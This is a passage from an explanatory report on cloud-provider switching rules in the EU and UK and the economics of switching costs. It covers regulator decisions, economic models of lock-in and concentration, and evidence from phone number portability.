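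Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until early June 2027, to comply. Two provisions bear most directly on switching. Article 6(6) prohibits a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between the software and services they access through its platform. Kirkwood suggests it could be used to separate a provider's software from its cloud. Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time data portability, whereas the Data Act mainly covers transfers when a customer leaves. A gatekeeper that does not comply can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

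It is unclear how much these provisions help an ordinary cloud customer. Both protect "end users", but the DMA treats companies that use a platform to serve their own customers as "business users", who have separate rights. The leisure firm, whose members book through an app on Azure, looks like a business user. Kirkwood points out that few of the DMA's other provisions were written with the cloud in mind either.

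The Commission seems to share some of that doubt. On the same day in November 2025, it opened a third investigation, into whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud sector, and that investigation is ongoing. Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks* reports that the Commission is still considering whether the market needs additional provisions.

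Amazon will challenge its designation in court, and Microsoft criticised the Commission for leaving out Google Cloud, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft's complaint has some merit. Google's cloud is smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's but was growing faster than either at the end of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026). The DMA's new duties also don't cover Google, the largest owner of AI chips, although the Data Act still applies to it.

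### What the UK found, and what it accepted instead of rules

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, started a study of the cloud market in October 2022 and referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a year later. The CMA extended its deadline by four months and published its final decision on 31 July 2025. It identified two main obstacles for customers who want to switch providers or use several: the cost and difficulty of connecting clouds, and Microsoft's licensing of its business software.

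The best-known number from that decision is the yearly switching rate of under 1%, which Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025) also reported. The law firm Mills & Reeve applies the same figure to customers who switch "and/or use multiple clouds", which is too broad, since using a second provider is much more common than leaving the first. The inquiry gathered much of its evidence in 2023 and 2024, so the rate may largely predate the free-switching programmes. It is therefore more useful as a baseline for judging later measures than as evidence of whether those programmes worked.

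The inquiry group recommended that the CMA prioritise investigations into whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services. This status, created by a 2024 law, lets the CMA impose binding conduct requirements on a company and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. Both companies criticised the group's report (ITPro, *'Misses the mark'*).

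The CMA's board met on 25 March 2026 without its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, who recused himself. It chose not to open a cloud investigation. It accepted voluntary commitments from both companies, which it published on 31 March, and planned a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software instead. The CMA judged that this was the fastest way to help customers and that it could always return to formal powers. For customers who leave, the commitments remove several of the restrictions from 2024:

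- AWS extended its free-transfer period from 90 days, to which it had already risen, to 180 days. Microsoft went from 60 to 180.
- Microsoft, which had covered only customers who left Azure altogether, now also covers those who move a single service.
- Microsoft's offer now includes transfers over its own faster network from its UK data centres.
- Both companies write free switching into UK customers' contracts, so it becomes a legal right. AWS had previously reserved the right to change its programme at any time.

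Customers who use several clouds at once pay for transfers at cost, as in the EU. AWS and Microsoft also agreed to link their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, so customers no longer have to set up that part of the network themselves. AWS planned to start in London and include some free capacity. Each company will take requests from customers and competitors for better technical connections. They also promised to apply in the UK the common standards they adopt under the Data Act, so British customers stand to gain from EU rules that the UK has not passed.

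Some items on the companies' lists have little to do with leaving their clouds. Microsoft's AI migration agent, launched in November 2025, helps customers move from their own servers into Azure, though the CMA expects such tools to help with switching in future. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* includes a simpler way to sign up for AWS with a Google, GitHub or Apple login. Amazon's documentation in a format that AI tools can read is more promising for switching, because an AI coding agent that rewrites software for another cloud needs an exact description of the original service.

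Opinion on the bargain was divided. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) noted that the CMA passed over the binding route its own inquiry recommended. Kip Meek, who chaired that inquiry, nevertheless called the outcome "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, partly because voluntary steps carry less risk of unintended consequences. In the same article, Simon Hansford of Civo, which competes with both companies, warned that such commitments are difficult to enforce. The contract terms address part of this worry, since a customer could sue over a transfer fee, but nobody could sue over a promise to keep developing a management tool.

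### The October 2026 progress check

The CMA reviewed progress on 16 October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by then AWS and Microsoft had linked their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's, and had dropped their fees for departing customers. The regulator still saw barriers to switching and to using several clouds, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). It wants simpler logins and systems that can move between providers without extra hurdles.

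The CMA's November questionnaire on logins also covers Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications in standard packages called containers. In principle, an application that runs on Kubernetes at one provider can run at another. These topics suggest that the CMA now considers the cost of moving data largely dealt with and the engineering work the remaining problem. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. That decision will depend partly on how many customers have used the new terms, and both companies have agreed to share these figures with the CMA.

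The CMA is handling Microsoft's licences separately because it saw no progress on them in March. It opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026 and proposed giving the company strategic market status on 16 October. The proposal covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases, and would make Microsoft the third company with that status, after Google and Apple. The CMA wants to examine early on how Microsoft licenses its software to rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than its Copilot assistant. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open and interoperable.

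The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Designation alone would not change prices. The CMA would still have to draft a conduct requirement on licensing and consult on it, so the leisure firm could wait a long time before its Microsoft software became cheaper to run on AWS.

### The United States and the comparison

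The United States has no federal rule on cloud switching. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of its two competition authorities, asked for public comments on cloud providers' business practices in March 2023 and received complaints about egress fees, minimum-spend contracts and software licences. In late 2024 the press reported that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft that included cloud licensing. In January 2025, after examining large cloud providers' partnerships with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, FTC staff warned that these could make it more costly for the developers to switch clouds. The warning is not binding, but it addresses frontier compute more directly than anything in the European rules.

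Brazil's competition authority is investigating Microsoft's conduct in business software and cloud computing, and Japan's is examining whether Azure restricts customers and rivals from combining services across providers.

| Regime | Who must comply | Main requirements | Penalty | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Every cloud provider with customers in the EU | Two months' notice at most, 30 days' transition, data export, help with functional equivalence (infrastructure) or open interfaces (other services), no switching charges | Set by each member state | Applies since 12 September 2025; switching charges end on 12 January 2027 |
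| EU Digital Markets Act | Amazon for AWS, Microsoft for Azure | No restriction on switching between software services; continuous data portability | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Designation on 8 December 2026; compliance due by June 2027 |
| UK cloud commitments | AWS and Microsoft, voluntarily | Free data transfer for 180 days when leaving, transfers at cost for parallel use, direct links between clouds | No fine; customers can rely on their contracts, and the CMA can open a formal investigation | Published on 31 March 2026; next review in spring 2027 |
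| UK case on business software | Microsoft, if designated | None yet; licensing terms for rival clouds are an early priority | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking a later conduct requirement | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 |

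## Does economic theory say that easier switching lowers concentration?

Economic theory gives no single answer. The case for the European and British rules is that suppliers compete harder when customers can leave, and in most economic models, strong lock-in raises prices. The effect on concentration is less predictable. When switching gets easier, a large supplier can lose customers who had wanted to leave, but it can also stop overcharging them and so end up with a larger share of the market than it would otherwise have had.

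### Harvesting and investing

A supplier can charge locked-in customers more, up to the point where leaving becomes worthwhile. Economists call this harvesting. Expecting that income, a supplier also has reason to charge little at first to win customers who will stay, which economists call investing.

Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) begins with a customer who buys one unit in each of two periods. Two identical suppliers compete for the customer, and neither can promise future prices. Suppose a unit costs 20 to supply and switching costs the customer 10. In the second period, the customer's supplier can charge 30, because the rival cannot profitably charge less than 20 and switching would cost the customer another 10. Competition for that extra 10 of profit pushes the first-period price down to 10. The customer pays 40 in all, the same as two units would cost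 without lock-in.

In Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), suppliers compete hard for market share early on, and later prices can be as high as if they had colluded. Real suppliers may spend the profit they expect from those later prices on advertising instead of early discounts, and then customers lose.

A supplier that must charge old and new customers the same price has to trade off earning more from existing customers (harvesting) against attracting new ones with a lower price (investing). Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* analyzes how easier switching affects that price. Easier switching pushes the price down because existing customers are harder to keep, and because price cuts attract more customers when they worry less about being overcharged once the supplier has grown. But it also pushes the price up, because each new customer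 is worth less if it may soon leave, and because the supplier can win over a rival's customers with a smaller discount. The net effect depends on how many customers are new, how much suppliers care about future income, and how large each supplier already is.

### When lock-in lowers prices

For a long time most economists thought that suppliers' incentive to charge locked-in customers more usually outweighs their incentive to cut prices to attract new ones. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) models two suppliers over infinitely many periods, with new customers arriving and some old ones leaving in each. Prices and profits in the model are higher than they would be without switching costs.

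Dube, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, challenged this view with a model in which switching costs could lower prices. Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argued that their result holds fairly generally when switching costs are low. Cabral (2012), in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, then showed that the average price first falls and later rises as the switching cost increases.

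Cabral's formulas for a simple case show why. Two suppliers with no costs compete for one customer, whose preference varies evenly between half a unit in favour of one supplier and half a unit in favour of the other. Each supplier values income next period half as much as income today. The figures below are calculated from those formulas.

| Switching cost | Current supplier's price | Challenger's price | Chance that the customer stays | Average price paid |
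|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 75% | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |

A moderate switching cost forces the challenger to offer a discount, and the customer takes it often enough to lower the average price. When the switching cost is high, the customer never takes the discount. In Cabral's more general version, the current supplier's price then rises without limit. Patient suppliers invest more, so for them the average price falls over a wider range of switching costs. If one supplier is much better than the other, however, even small switching costs raise the average price unless both suppliers are very patient.

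In the table, the average price is lowest when the customer switches a quarter of the time. Under 1% of UK cloud customers switch each year, which suggests that cloud computing is on the part of the curve where higher switching costs raise prices. Easier switching should therefore lower cloud prices, unless customers stay mainly because they are content.

### A market that becomes cheaper and more concentrated

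Prices can fall without concentration falling. Suppose supplier A has 80 old customers, supplier B has 20, and 40 new customers arrive. Each customer buys one unit, supplying it costs nothing, B charges 5, and switching costs an old customer 10. Each supplier must charge all its customers the same price.

A can charge 15 and keep its old customers, because moving to B would also cost them 15 (B's price of 5 plus the switching cost). It earns 80 × 15 = 1,200, and all the newcomers go to B. If A instead matches B's price, it keeps its old customers and wins half of the newcomers, but earns only 100 × 5 = 500. A therefore harvests its old customers by charging 15, and its share falls from 80% to 57%.

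If a new rule removes the switching cost, A loses every customer by charging more than 5. It therefore matches B's price, splits the newcomers with B and ends up with 71% of the market.

| | Switching cost of 10 | No switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| A's price | 15 | 5 |
| A's customers | 80 | 100 |
| B's customers | 60 | 40 |
| A's share | 57% | 71% |
| Average price paid | 10.71 | 5 |
| Concentration index (HHI) | 5,102 | 5,918 |

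The rule more than halves the average price but leaves the market more concentrated than it would otherwise be, because A's high price no longer drives newcomers to B.

The example assumes that B holds its price at 5 and would match any lower price, so A cannot gain by undercutting it. Farrell and Klemperer explain why an example like this needs a fixed price. When every customer has the same switching cost, each supplier wants either to undercut its rival or to charge just below the rival's price plus the switching cost, and often no pair of prices is stable. The example also assumes that A thinks only about the current period. If A cared about later income, it might harvest less to win newcomers.

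The result depends most on the assumption that, at equal prices, old customers stay where they are even when leaving costs nothing. If they chose afresh instead, the 140 customers would split evenly, and A's share would fall to 50% and the index to 5,000. That is below the 5,102 of the market with switching costs, so the result reverses. Easier switching lowers concentration in this example only if customers who are free to leave reconsider their choice.

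*Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* models the right to keep a mobile number when switching carriers. It similarly finds that this right lowers prices but may speed up concentration instead of helping small firms grow.

### Do market shares converge?

In the example with switching costs, the large supplier shrinks because it prefers harvesting to growth. Economists call such a supplier a "fat cat". In Beggs and Klemperer's model the same thing happens period after period. Each supplier's price depends on its own cost, its rival's cost and its share in the previous period:

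price = own cost + a + b × (previous share) + g × (rival's cost − own cost)

The constants a, b and g are all positive, so a larger supplier charges more than an equally efficient smaller one. It wins fewer newcomers, and its share moves back towards a long-run level:

share after t periods = long-run share + kᵗ × (starting share − long-run share)

Because k is between zero and one half, the gap more than halves each period. If two otherwise equal suppliers start with shares of 80% and 20%, the larger one's share is below 65% after one period and below 57.5% after two.

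Some economists conclude from such models that easier switching would raise concentration, because large suppliers would compete harder. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) lists this among the competing predictions in the literature. The conclusion also depends on the assumption about habit. If every customer chose again in each period, a supplier's past share would stop mattering and the market would reach its long-run shares immediately.

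Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, also model a dominant firm that charges more and gives up market share, but in their model higher switching costs slow that loss of share. Easier switching would then make the suppliers' shares converge sooner. They conclude that switching costs are a concern only in concentrated markets, and that in the long run these costs make competition fiercer.

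Market shares need not settle. *Multi-period Competition with Switching Costs* (1996), a different paper with almost the same title as Beggs and Klemperer's, assumes that customers stay in the market for a limited time. The two suppliers may then take turns at dominance, with one charging its existing customers high prices while the other wins new customers.

Easier switching can raise concentration when network effects are strong. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, as when software developers write programs for the most popular operating system. Chen (2014), in *How do Switching Costs Affect Market Concentration and Prices in Network Industries?*, simulated a market with two suppliers. With strong network effects and customers who had to buy from one of the two, the concentration index was 5,200 at a switching cost of 3, close to the minimum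 of 5,000 for two suppliers. At a switching cost of 1, it was 6,640, because the suppliers competed to dominate the whole market instead of each profiting from its own half.

Chen's result reversed when customers had an acceptable alternative outside the market, such as doing without the product. Switching costs then raised concentration, so reducing them would lower it. The simulation is simple, with one customer choosing at a time and considering only the present. But the case with an outside alternative is the closer match for most cloud customers, because they can run their own servers. It fits less well for a company whose applications depend on services that exist only in the cloud.

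### Which conditions fit cloud computing

Growth gives suppliers a reason to invest. In the two-supplier example, A would match B's price despite the switching cost if more than 320 newcomers arrived, and the rule would then not change either supplier's share. UK cloud spending grows by nearly 30% a year. Even if all of that growth came from customers with no existing provider, they would account for less than a quarter of the next year's spending, a smaller proportion than the 40 newcomers among 140 customers in the example. In practice, much of the growth comes from existing customers, who tend to add work to the cloud they already use. Growth alone is therefore unlikely to stop providers from harvesting, although a patient provider would start cutting prices at much slower growth than the 320-newcomer threshold implies.

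Cloud providers also charge different customers different prices, through free credits and negotiated discounts. If A could charge old customers 15 and newcomers 5, it would have 71% of the market with or without the switching cost. Easier switching would lower the old customers' price to 5 without changing concentration. In some such models that Farrell and Klemperer review, a supplier's prices don't depend on its existing share, so a large supplier has no special reason to shrink. With three or more suppliers, competition also gives customers better initial offers, which return the profit that suppliers later earn from them. These models fit large cloud customers well, but small ones that pay list prices are closer to the original example.

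Differences in quality can matter more than size. Suppose that B still charges 5 and customers would pay 6 more for its service than for A's. With the switching cost, A could charge its old customers 9 and keep them all. Without it, A would have to pay customers to stay, and B would take the whole market. If A's service were better by the same amount, A would take everyone. Customers' tastes differ in practice, so the shift would be partial, but its direction would depend on which service was better. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu call this a "flight to quality". It is probably weak for basic cloud services, since many of Jigsaw's interviewees thought the main providers were much the same. It could be stronger for databases and AI services.

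Farrell and Klemperer show that if economies of scale give a larger supplier lower costs, it may charge less than its rivals, and a small lead can grow into complete dominance. Switching costs hinder large entrants more than small ones. A small entrant can survive on unattached customers who are put off by the incumbent's high prices, while a large one must also win over some of the incumbent's existing customers. Cloud providers need many customers to cover the cost of their data centres, so easier switching should help a big challenger such as Google or Oracle more than a small one. It may even hurt the small challenger if incumbents lower the high prices that gave it its main opening.

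Many cloud customers use several suppliers at once, which the two-supplier example leaves out. If A's 80 old customers each moved a quarter of their purchases to B, A would lose 20 units of sales without any of them switching. A second supplier can also strengthen a customer's bargaining position. However, Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Competition in the Cloud*, cite a 2026 study by Hosseini, Farahani and Kumar in which compatibility between clouds could soften competition and raise prices. They also cite Do and Miklós-Thal (2025), who found that a ban on above-cost egress fees can either help or harm welfare when customers use several clouds, because providers use the fees to charge those customers more.

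### A model of egress fees

Biglaiser and colleagues, with a grant from Microsoft, modelled the fees that the Data Act will abolish. In their model, two equally large clouds compete over two periods, and customers' needs change between the periods. Each cloud sets its first-period price and its egress fee at the start, and its second-period price later. A customer that leaves pays the fee and does the work of moving, and its old provider pays to transfer the data.

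The table applies their formulas to values from one of their illustrations. The work of moving costs the customer 0.4, the transfer costs the provider 0.2, and a customer with the strongest preference values its favourite cloud at 1 more than the other.

| | No regulation | Fee capped at the transfer cost | Fee banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress fee | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second-period price | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
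| Customers who switch | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Each provider's share | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the model, a ban more than quadruples switching but leaves concentration unchanged, because as many customers move in one direction as in the other. This result follows from assuming two identical providers, so the model cannot be used to predict what would happen between AWS and a smaller rival. The 20% figure is the efficient one. Under a ban, the provider pays for the transfer, so some customers move even though their gain is smaller than the full cost of the move.

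Providers can undo part of the rule's effect by making moving technically harder, for example by steering customers towards proprietary tools. With these values, a cap at cost gives both clouds a reason to do this, but a complete ban does not. If the work of moving cost more than 0.475, any cap would give them that reason. The paper therefore treats the Data Act's interoperability duties as a necessary addition to the Act's ban on fees.

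Long-term contracts also let providers get around a fee cap. A provider that has to cut its fee by 0.1 can also cut the price of staying by 0.1 and recover the money through a higher first-period price. The price gap between staying and leaving does not change, so the same number of customers leave. Committed-spend contracts let providers do this to some extent.

### Predictions to test

If lock-in was strong, prices for existing customers should fall when switching becomes easier. The largest suppliers should cut these prices most, because they have the most locked-in customers to charge high prices. Offers to new customers should become less generous, since a customer who can easily leave is worth less to a supplier. A study of introductory offers alone could therefore find that prices rose, and a study of renewals alone could overstate the benefit. If lock-in was weak, the average price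 could rise.

A rule that makes switching easier should raise switching rates if customers' needs differ or change, as in the model of egress fees. But a rule can also work without raising them. In the two-supplier example, nobody switches after the rule, yet A cuts its price by two-thirds because its customers could leave. Flat switching rates alongside falling prices suggest that the threat of leaving is enough to lower prices. If prices don't change either, the rule may have failed to remove the real obstacle, or customers may already have been content.

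Easier switching could raise or lower concentration. Concentration should fall if a large supplier has been keeping customers who would prefer a rival, or if its customers have an acceptable alternative outside the market. It should end up higher than it otherwise would be if the large supplier is the better one, or if that supplier stops charging locked-in customers high prices and they stay with it out of habit. Where suppliers negotiate prices with each customer, market shares may hardly change.

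Comparing concentration before and after a rule is not enough to tell these cases apart. In the two-supplier example, the index falls from 6,800 to 5,918 after the rule takes effect, but without the rule it would have fallen further, to 5,102. A fair test would compare the market with a similar one that did not adopt the rule or adopted it at a different time.

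## What happened when phone numbers became portable?

After regulators gave customers the right to keep their phone numbers when changing carriers, prices usually fell, while concentration fell in some markets and rose in others. Number portability is a good test of the theory because it removed only one switching cost, and because countries adopted it at different times, which allows a fair comparison.

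### How a number moves between carriers

A business with a US toll-free number pays for the calls it receives. Before these numbers became portable, the three digits after 800 determined which long-distance company carried the call. A hotel chain that moved from AT&T to MCI therefore needed a new number and had to reprint every advertisement and business card that showed the old one.

Portability replaced those three digits with a database. According to the Federal Register (1996), the US government's official journal, from 1 May 1993 local phone companies looked up each toll-free number in it to find which long-distance carrier the business had chosen. The technology was available in 1987, but the court that oversaw AT&T's break-up had ruled that it belonged to AT&T. According to Viard, that ruling delayed portability by six years.

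Mobile portability began in Singapore in 1997 and reached the United States on 24 November 2003. An American customer asks the new carrier to take over the number. The new carrier sends a request to the old one, which must release the number, and a shared database then directs calls to the new network. The process normally took two to three hours, and no carrier could opt out. Under the law quoted in the Federal Register (1999), all carriers share the cost of portability. Uruguay's system, launched in January 2022, is slower, with transfers taking up to three business days and customers limited to three a year, according to the SAMENA Council, a telecoms industry association.

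Moving a phone number to another carrier changes only one entry in a database. Calls work the same way on every network, so nobody has to rewrite software, as a company often must when it leaves its cloud provider.

### Toll-free numbers and large business customers

The toll-free market of the early 1990s is the closest match to the business cloud market. AT&T's largest customers signed committed-spend contracts of three to nine years, with an average of 3.7. Viard collected 219 such contracts that AT&T filed with the regulator between February 1990 and October 1994. Some included toll-free calls, and others covered only ordinary calls, which a customer could always move to another carrier. The contracts for only ordinary calls therefore show what would have happened to prices without the new rule.

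Prices fell by 7.8% on contracts that included toll-free calls and did not change significantly on the others. Of that fall, 3.4 points came between August 1991, when the regulator committed to the new system, and the system's start, and the other 4.4 points came afterward. Toll-free calls made up only 31% of the average contract, so a 4.4% fall in the price of the whole contract implies a fall of about 14% for toll-free calls. Including the earlier 3.4 points raises that estimate to about 25%. Viard also found a fall of around 14% in the rates that AT&T and MCI offered large customers who bought toll-free service separately.

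Bigger customers gained more from portability. For each doubling of a contract's value, AT&T's margin fell a further 2.4% after portability, so the margin on the largest contract fell 12% more than on the smallest. Viard concludes that large users had been more locked in, though they may also have bargained harder once they could leave. Toll-free minutes grew almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999. In theory, easier switching could have raised prices in a market growing that fast, but they fell.

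Portability alone would have done little for a company with three years left on its contract. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, therefore added a rule called "fresh look". AT&T customers whose bundled contracts included toll-free service had 90 days from 1 May 1993 to cancel without penalty. AT&T renegotiated many contracts before customers could use this right. Its rival Sprint complained that AT&T had sharply raised rates for customers who cancelled but needed to stay on its network temporarily after the 90 days. Sprint also said that AT&T had sent customers letters falsely claiming that rivals' deals were illegal. The FCC rejected the complaint in *Competition in the Interstate Interexchange Marketplace* (1995).

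AT&T wanted every carrier's customers to have the right. The FCC refused because its reasons for granting the right did not apply to AT&T's rivals, according to the agency's *Competition in the Interstate Interexchange Marketplace* (1996). AT&T sued but dropped the case as pointless after the 90 days ran out.

The 14% figure combines the effects of portability and fresh look, because fresh look took effect on the same day and covered only contracts with toll-free calls. But MCI's toll-free prices also fell, even though its customers had no right to cancel, so portability probably accounts for much of the effect. Competition from AT&T's lower prices could also have pushed MCI's prices down.

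The FCC also lifted its cap on AT&T's toll-free prices two weeks after portability began. Viard argues that the cap had not been holding prices down, and that removing it could only have raised them. A remaining weakness is that he could not see which companies had signed each contract or how many calls they made, so he inferred the mix of calls from the contract terms. The FCC also required carriers to charge new and existing customers the same price, which cloud providers do not have to do.

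No one counted how many toll-free customers switched. Before toll-free numbers became portable, the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Stands to Lose Dominance in 800 Number Business* reported a poll in which 46% of large corporations said they might change carrier. But by August 1993, AT&T had kept most of its large corporate customers and won $710 million of additional business, according to a newspaper article that Sprint cited in its complaint. The FCC attributed this partly to AT&T's ability to match rivals' offers. Some customers also moved to AT&T from smaller carriers. A New Jersey candy distributor did so because AT&T offered to help promote the distributor's number, 1-800-CANDYBAR (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

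AT&T's share of the toll-free market fell from 80% in early 1990 to 67% in late 1994, which cut its contribution to the concentration index from 6,400 points to about 4,490. The Los Angeles Times put the share at about 70% shortly before portability. If that is roughly right, AT&T lost about ten points in the three years before portability and only three in the year and a half after it. Portability lowered prices, but there is little sign that it sped up the decline in AT&T's share.

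### Mobile prices

Chen and colleagues studied US mobile portability using the prices that carriers advertised in 26 metropolitan areas from January 2003 to June 2004. After adjusting for differences between plans, such as the number of minutes included, they found that prices fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract.

The result is fragile, since dropping the first two months and the last month of data shrinks the fall to 2.1%. Portability also started on the same day in every US city, so the study has no cities without it for comparison and can only compare prices before and after. Any other change that reached all carriers at the end of 2003 would look like an effect of portability. Advertised prices exclude private offers to customers who threaten to leave.

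Park (2005), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that prices fell by $0.50 a month for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.30 for medium plans and $8.00 for large ones. Park's explanation is that carriers had been overcharging customers who found it hardest to change their number. That matches the larger cuts on bigger toll-free contracts. However, Chen and colleagues used similar data, so the two studies are not independent tests.

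Chen and colleagues also found that large carriers cut their prices more than small ones, as the theory predicts for suppliers with many locked-in customers. In Dallas, the largest carrier, Cingular, cut its advertised prices by 10.3%, while the two smallest, Verizon and T-Mobile, raised theirs by 12.5% and 6.2%. One of their estimates implies that, across all cities, carriers with less than about 13% of a city's customers raised prices.

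This finding depends heavily on method. A simple comparison shows no significant difference between large and small carriers. A significant difference appears only when the researchers adjust for the possibility that a carrier is large because its service is good. They do this by predicting a carrier's size from whether its parent company had inherited the local telephone monopoly in 1984, which was true in only 25 of the 164 combinations of carrier and city.

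The European evidence on prices is broader. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, followed 47 carriers in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006. They estimate that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15% and was worth at least €2.15 a quarter to each person, or €880 million a quarter in all. Most of these countries adopted portability because the European Commission instructed them to, so they are less likely to have done so in response to domestic price trends.

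But the largest study, *Out of the Trap* (Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria, 2022), found that revenue per user rose by 16% after portability and the average carrier's operating profit rose by $47 million a quarter. The increase came from prepaid customers, who have no contract. Prices for contract customers barely changed. The study followed 563 carriers in 178 countries from 2000 to 2017 and compared countries that had introduced portability with those that had not.

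Their explanation is that carriers had been selling prepaid service cheaply to attract people whom they could later move to expensive contracts. Once those customers could keep their numbers when they switched, they were worth less to the carrier, and the cheap offers ended. The theory predicts this weaker incentive to invest in new customers. But revenue per user is an imperfect measure of price, because it also rises when people make more calls or start using mobile data. Comparing countries removes worldwide trends in phone use, but not every difference in how quickly use grew in each country.

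The European and American studies deserve more weight on prices, because Cho and colleagues separated changes in price from changes in demand, and the American studies measured prices directly. Neither group rules out that prepaid customers in poorer countries paid more.

### Switching and the role of contracts

Before US mobile portability began, carriers warned that churn, the rate at which customers leave, would soar. Techdirt's *Number Portability Remains Popular, Churn Stays Low* (2005) reported that three million subscribers took their number to a new carrier between December 2004 and April 2005. Carriers said churn was falling over the same period. Some of those subscribers would presumably have switched without portability and given up their old number.

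Techdirt attributed the low churn to long contracts. Portability let customers keep their numbers, but contracts in Chen and colleagues' data hardly changed. Two-year contracts made up 54.2% of plans before portability and 54.7% after, and the average fee for leaving early went from $173 to $170.

In some countries carriers seem to have used contracts to replace the lock-in they had lost. *An Examination of Numerical Portability in Mobile Communication in Uruguay* (Gandelman, Roldán and Viera, 2025) found that Uruguayan carriers responded to portability by moving more customers from prepaid service to contracts, which partly offset the fall in switching costs. *The Asymmetric Impact of Customer Information Portability on Service Competition* (Wei and Zhu, 2018) covered 218 carriers in 52 countries and found that after portability, contract customers became a larger share of large carriers'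 customers and a smaller share of small carriers'. Small carriers mainly gained prepaid customers, who spend less.

### Why concentration rose in some markets and fell in others

US mobile customers moved toward the higher-rated carrier, the "flight to quality" that Chen and colleagues describe. In a 2003 *Consumer Reports* survey, customers rated Verizon 73 out of 100 on average and AT&T's mobile business, by then a separate company, 62. The two cut their prices by almost the same amount, 5.6% and 5.7%, but Verizon's average share across 25 cities rose by 1.3 percentage points, while AT&T's fell by 4.2, more than a fifth of its customers.

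The effect on concentration depends on whether the better carrier is already large. In San Francisco, AT&T was the biggest carrier with 36% of customers. Its share fell to 22%, and Verizon took the lead with 31%, about the same share as before. In Dallas, the biggest carrier, Cingular, had made the deepest price cut and grew from 35% to 42%, while AT&T fell from 24% to 18%. The two carriers' combined contribution to the city's concentration index rose by about 250 points. Dallas looks like the theoretical case in which a large supplier stops overcharging its customers and grows as a result. The shares come from a survey of roughly 500 to 3,500 households per city, so small changes in any one city may be due to chance.

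Discounts for calls within a network can favour large carriers. In a hypothetical market, a call costs 5 cents a minute within a network and 15 cents between networks. A customer who phones people at random pays an average of 9 cents a minute at a carrier with 60% of all subscribers and 14 cents at a carrier with 10%. Some of the small carrier's customers stay only to keep their number, and portability lets them move to the large one. *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*, by Shi, Chiang and Rhee, uses this mechanism to explain how portability could raise concentration in Hong Kong, which introduced it in March 1999.

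Portability also makes such discounts harder to use, because callers can no longer tell from a number which network it belongs to. Buehler and Haucap (2003) argue in *Mobile Number Portability* that callers who do not know what a call will cost are less sensitive to its price. Each carrier can then charge more for connecting calls to its own customers. The paper concludes that portability could raise or lower welfare overall.

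The old market leader may also earn more by letting customers leave than by cutting everyone's price, like the "fat cat" of the theory. Many of its customers signed up before it had serious rivals and now want to leave. *A Steady State Approach to a Network Externality Market With Switching Costs* (Keller, Miller and Wei, 2010) found that leaders cut their prices less than other carriers did after portability. Consistent with this, *Pro-Competition Public Policy in Network Markets with Switching Costs* (Wei and Zhu, 2010) found that small carriers gained market share while large carriers' profits rose. The smaller price cuts by leaders conflict with the larger cuts that Chen and colleagues found among big American carriers. One possible reason is that former state monopolies led many of the world's markets, while the largest carrier in a typical US city had about 35% of customers.

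Keller and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and incomplete. In their table, the average concentration index falls from 3,790 before portability to 3,340 after it, although they write that it rose. The 450-point fall also does not isolate the effect of the rule. Average income per head was about $8,000 in the "before" observations and $34,000 in the "after" ones, so the comparison is partly between poorer and richer countries.

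Across countries, number portability has lowered average prices where a transfer takes less than five days, but not where it takes longer. Slow transfers and transfer fees also help explain why customers in some countries rarely move their numbers. A study that treats every country with a portability law alike therefore mixes effective systems with systems that few people used.

In Uruguay, Gandelman and colleagues found that market concentration after numbers became portable rose when measured by subscribers but fell when measured by data traffic. They also estimate that portability is associated with 42–50% lower data prices worldwide, but that figure is so large that it probably also reflects other differences between countries.

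| Market | Prices | Switching | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US toll-free numbers, 1993 (Viard) | About 14% lower for the average customer | No full count; customers moved both to and from AT&T | AT&T's share fell from 80% to 67% between 1990 and 1994, probably mostly before portability |
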